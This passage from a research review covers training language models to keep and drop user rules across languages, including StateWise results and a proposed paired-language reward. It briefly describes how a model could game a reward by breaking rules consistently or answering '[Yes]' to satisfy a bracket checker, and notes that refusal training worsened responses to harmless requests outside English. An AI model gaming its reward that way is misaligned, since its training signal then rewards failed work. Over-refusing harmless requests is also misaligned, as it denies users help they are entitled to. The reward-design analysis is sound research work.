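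The effect on the models' abilities was tiny. They averaged 46.72 on a set of language tests, compared with 46.36 for models trained on the same curriculum without mixing. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference from models trained on the unmixed text in random order (46.44) was not.

So a model can represent translations much more similarly and still perform almost the same. These models had 98 million parameters and no training in following instructions, so the researchers couldn't have tested whether they keep rules. Larger models might benefit more, but until someone shows that they do, mixed text is better seen as preparation for training on rules than as a replacement for it.

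### Training only the last layers

The reply language may be much easier to fix. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-32B leaned towards English until about layer 55 and settled on the output language only after that. They therefore trained just its last two layers, about 5% of its parameters, on 2,000 business examples with questions and worked answers in languages other than English.

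The next table shows the results on other subjects, with English instructions and questions in the user's language. A reply counts as in the right language if it is in the same language as the question.

| Layers trained | Right language (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 60.5 |
| Last two | 99.6 | 74.4 |
| All | 99.9 | 78.8 |
| A random selection | 98.3 | 1.7 |

Training only the last two layers fixed the language almost as well as training the whole model, but training random layers destroyed the model's ability to answer the questions.

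As further evidence that the training left the model's reasoning intact, Tamo and colleagues report that the middle layers remained as similar across languages as before. The accuracy scores are better evidence, because the middle layers were frozen and so had to produce the same states from the same input.

This method might help a model that keeps replying in German after the user has returned to English. The training examples would have to include such conversations, because LinguaMap's examples are single requests that pull the model away from English. They should also include conversations in which the user asks for a fixed reply language. A model that learned only to match the language of the latest question might break the rule "always answer in English" as soon as the user wrote in Spanish.

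Late layers are a less obvious place to teach other rules. To keep a list item within four words, for example, the model has to retrieve the limit from an earlier message and apply it to new content, which probably involves the middle layers too.

### Learning to track rules

*StateWise*, from October 2026, trains models on changing rules, such as an 80-word limit that the user later withdraws. It measures the share of active rules that a reply follows and the share of withdrawn rules that it still follows. The second measure leaves out rules that a reply would often satisfy by chance.

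Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B kept 88.7% of the active rules at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Some of that drop may be due to added rules, since conversations began with one or two and could later have three active at once.

Asking the model to write down the current rules before each reply made things worse. Over whole conversations, it kept 58.7% of the active rules instead of 79.3%, and followed 16.2% of the withdrawn ones instead of 10.9%. Its lists matched the true set of rules only 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, invented others and never recorded a withdrawal.

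Software can keep the record instead, as in Zhu and Yuan's state anchoring. For comparison with StateWise, the researchers tested such an external record. A program given every change in the scripted conversation added a list of the active rules to the untrained model's prompt. This raised the share of active rules kept from 79.9% to 87.7% on a test set that included unfamiliar kinds of rule. When the list also included the withdrawn rules, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, the model followed 38.0% of them, up from 13.0% with no list.

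StateWise tries to teach the model to do this work itself, in three stages:

1. The model learns from examples to summarise the active and withdrawn rules, and to write replies that fit a correct summary.
2. It generates its own summaries and replies for new conversations, and trains on those that pass every check.
3. It goes through DPO on pairs of its own replies. In most pairs, the worse reply follows a withdrawn rule. In the rest, it breaks an active one.

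| Llama-3.1-8B | Active rules kept (%) | Withdrawn rules still followed (%) | Conversations without any error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| Untrained, with a list of active rules | 87.7 | 14.8 | 39.0 |
| After stage 2 | 85.3 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| After stage 3 | 83.4 | 9.4 | 37.0 |

After the second stage, 92% of the model's summaries were exactly right when the rules were of familiar kinds. Yet it followed withdrawn rules nearly twice as often as before training. This resembles the gap between recall and compliance, except that here the model followed rules it could identify as no longer in force.

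The third stage fixed this with only 931 pairs and 17 minutes of training. When all the pairs were about active rules instead, the model followed even more of the withdrawn ones (28.4%), and when the researchers shuffled the labels, the training had no effect. Training a model to keep rules more firmly seems to make it worse at dropping them when they are withdrawn, unless the training also shows it when to stop following them.

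The training also did some harm, as in the refusal studies. Llama's IFEval score fell from 72.5% to 66.0%, and its score at the third turn of Multi-IF fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones recovered most of the first loss and all of the second, but the model then followed 15.2% of withdrawn rules, no better than before training. The researchers suggest mixing general instruction data into the training, but they haven't tried it.

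The scripted changes in StateWise include unrelated digressions but no change of language. Its generator could add one, since it already tracks which rules are in force at every turn.

### A proposal for paired training

Training could combine StateWise's changing rules with PolyFact's idea of rewarding the same task in several languages together, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Each training conversation would come in versions with and without a language switch. Suppose the user writes, "From now on, put every answer in square brackets." A program can check this rule in any language, and a model would almost never use the brackets by chance.

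| Language of the rule | What happens to the rule | Language of the final request | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | It stays in force | English | In brackets |
| English | It stays in force | Spanish | In brackets |
| English | The user cancels it in English | English | No brackets |
| English | The user cancels it in English | Spanish | No brackets |
| English | The user cancels it in Spanish | Spanish | No brackets |

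The same five versions would also exist with the languages reversed. The Spanish and English replies wouldn't have to match in any other way, so a question about breakfast could get a different answer in each language.

The reward has to favour keeping the rules whether or not the language changes. Penalising any difference between the replies with and without a switch isn't enough, because a model could avoid the penalty by breaking the rules in the same way both times. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a similar idea in safety training, a method called MPO, which narrows the gap between a model's reward scores in English and in languages with less training text. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public MPO version of Llama-3.1-8B on one safety benchmark, it answered 3.9% of harmful requests outside English, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary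 version. Closing a gap evidently doesn't guarantee better behaviour, though one benchmark doesn't prove that the method fails.

The proposed reward would therefore start from whether each reply is right, and add a bonus if both are:

reward = (x + y) / 2 + xy / 2

Here x is 1 if the reply without a switch is right and 0 if it isn't, and y is defined the same way for the reply after a switch.

| Right replies in the pair | Reward for equality alone | Proposed reward |
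|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.5 |
| One | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

A model could get full marks under the first reward by ignoring every rule in every language. The second reward always rises when the model gets another reply right, and rises most when it gets the second reply in a pair right.

Training first on supervised examples would help the model succeed after a switch at least some of the time, so that the reward has something to reinforce. DPO pairs could then target specific mistakes, such as using brackets in Spanish after the user has cancelled the rule in English. StateWise's results suggest including pairs about both active and withdrawn rules. General instruction data in several languages should make up a large part of the training mix.

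### What could go wrong

The training could teach a model to be consistently wrong. If a translator turned "four words" into "four characters", the checker would reward Chinese replies that kept to the wrong limit. If the checker looked only for brackets, the model could learn to answer everything with "[Yes]". Each reply would also have to answer the question, and judging that often takes a human or another model.

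Training might also teach a model that a change of language never matters. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase real differences between languages and cultures, a worry that also divides researchers over medical advice. Scoring only whether the model follows its rules avoids some of this, but the training set would still need rules whose correct result depends on the language or the place, such as "answer in the language of my latest message" and "follow local customs wherever I'm eating". It would also need requests that apply to only one answer, or the model might treat every instruction as permanent.

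The benefits could vary by language and by kind of rule. Olmo's refusal training left its behaviour on harmless requests unchanged in English but made it much worse in other languages, which an average over all languages could have hidden. StateWise's summaries were exactly right only about half the time when the test included new kinds of rule, so a model trained on rules about brackets might not do as well with word limits. Developers should report results for each language, and leave some languages and kinds of rule out of training so they can test on them.

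The third stage of StateWise was cheap enough that researchers could try a small version of the proposal first. They could train one copy of a model on the paired conversations and another on the same number of English conversations, with the same rules and withdrawals but no language switches. If both copies kept rules equally well after a change of language, rule-keeping would have spread from English without multilingual training, as refusals largely did, and developers could avoid paying to translate the conversations.
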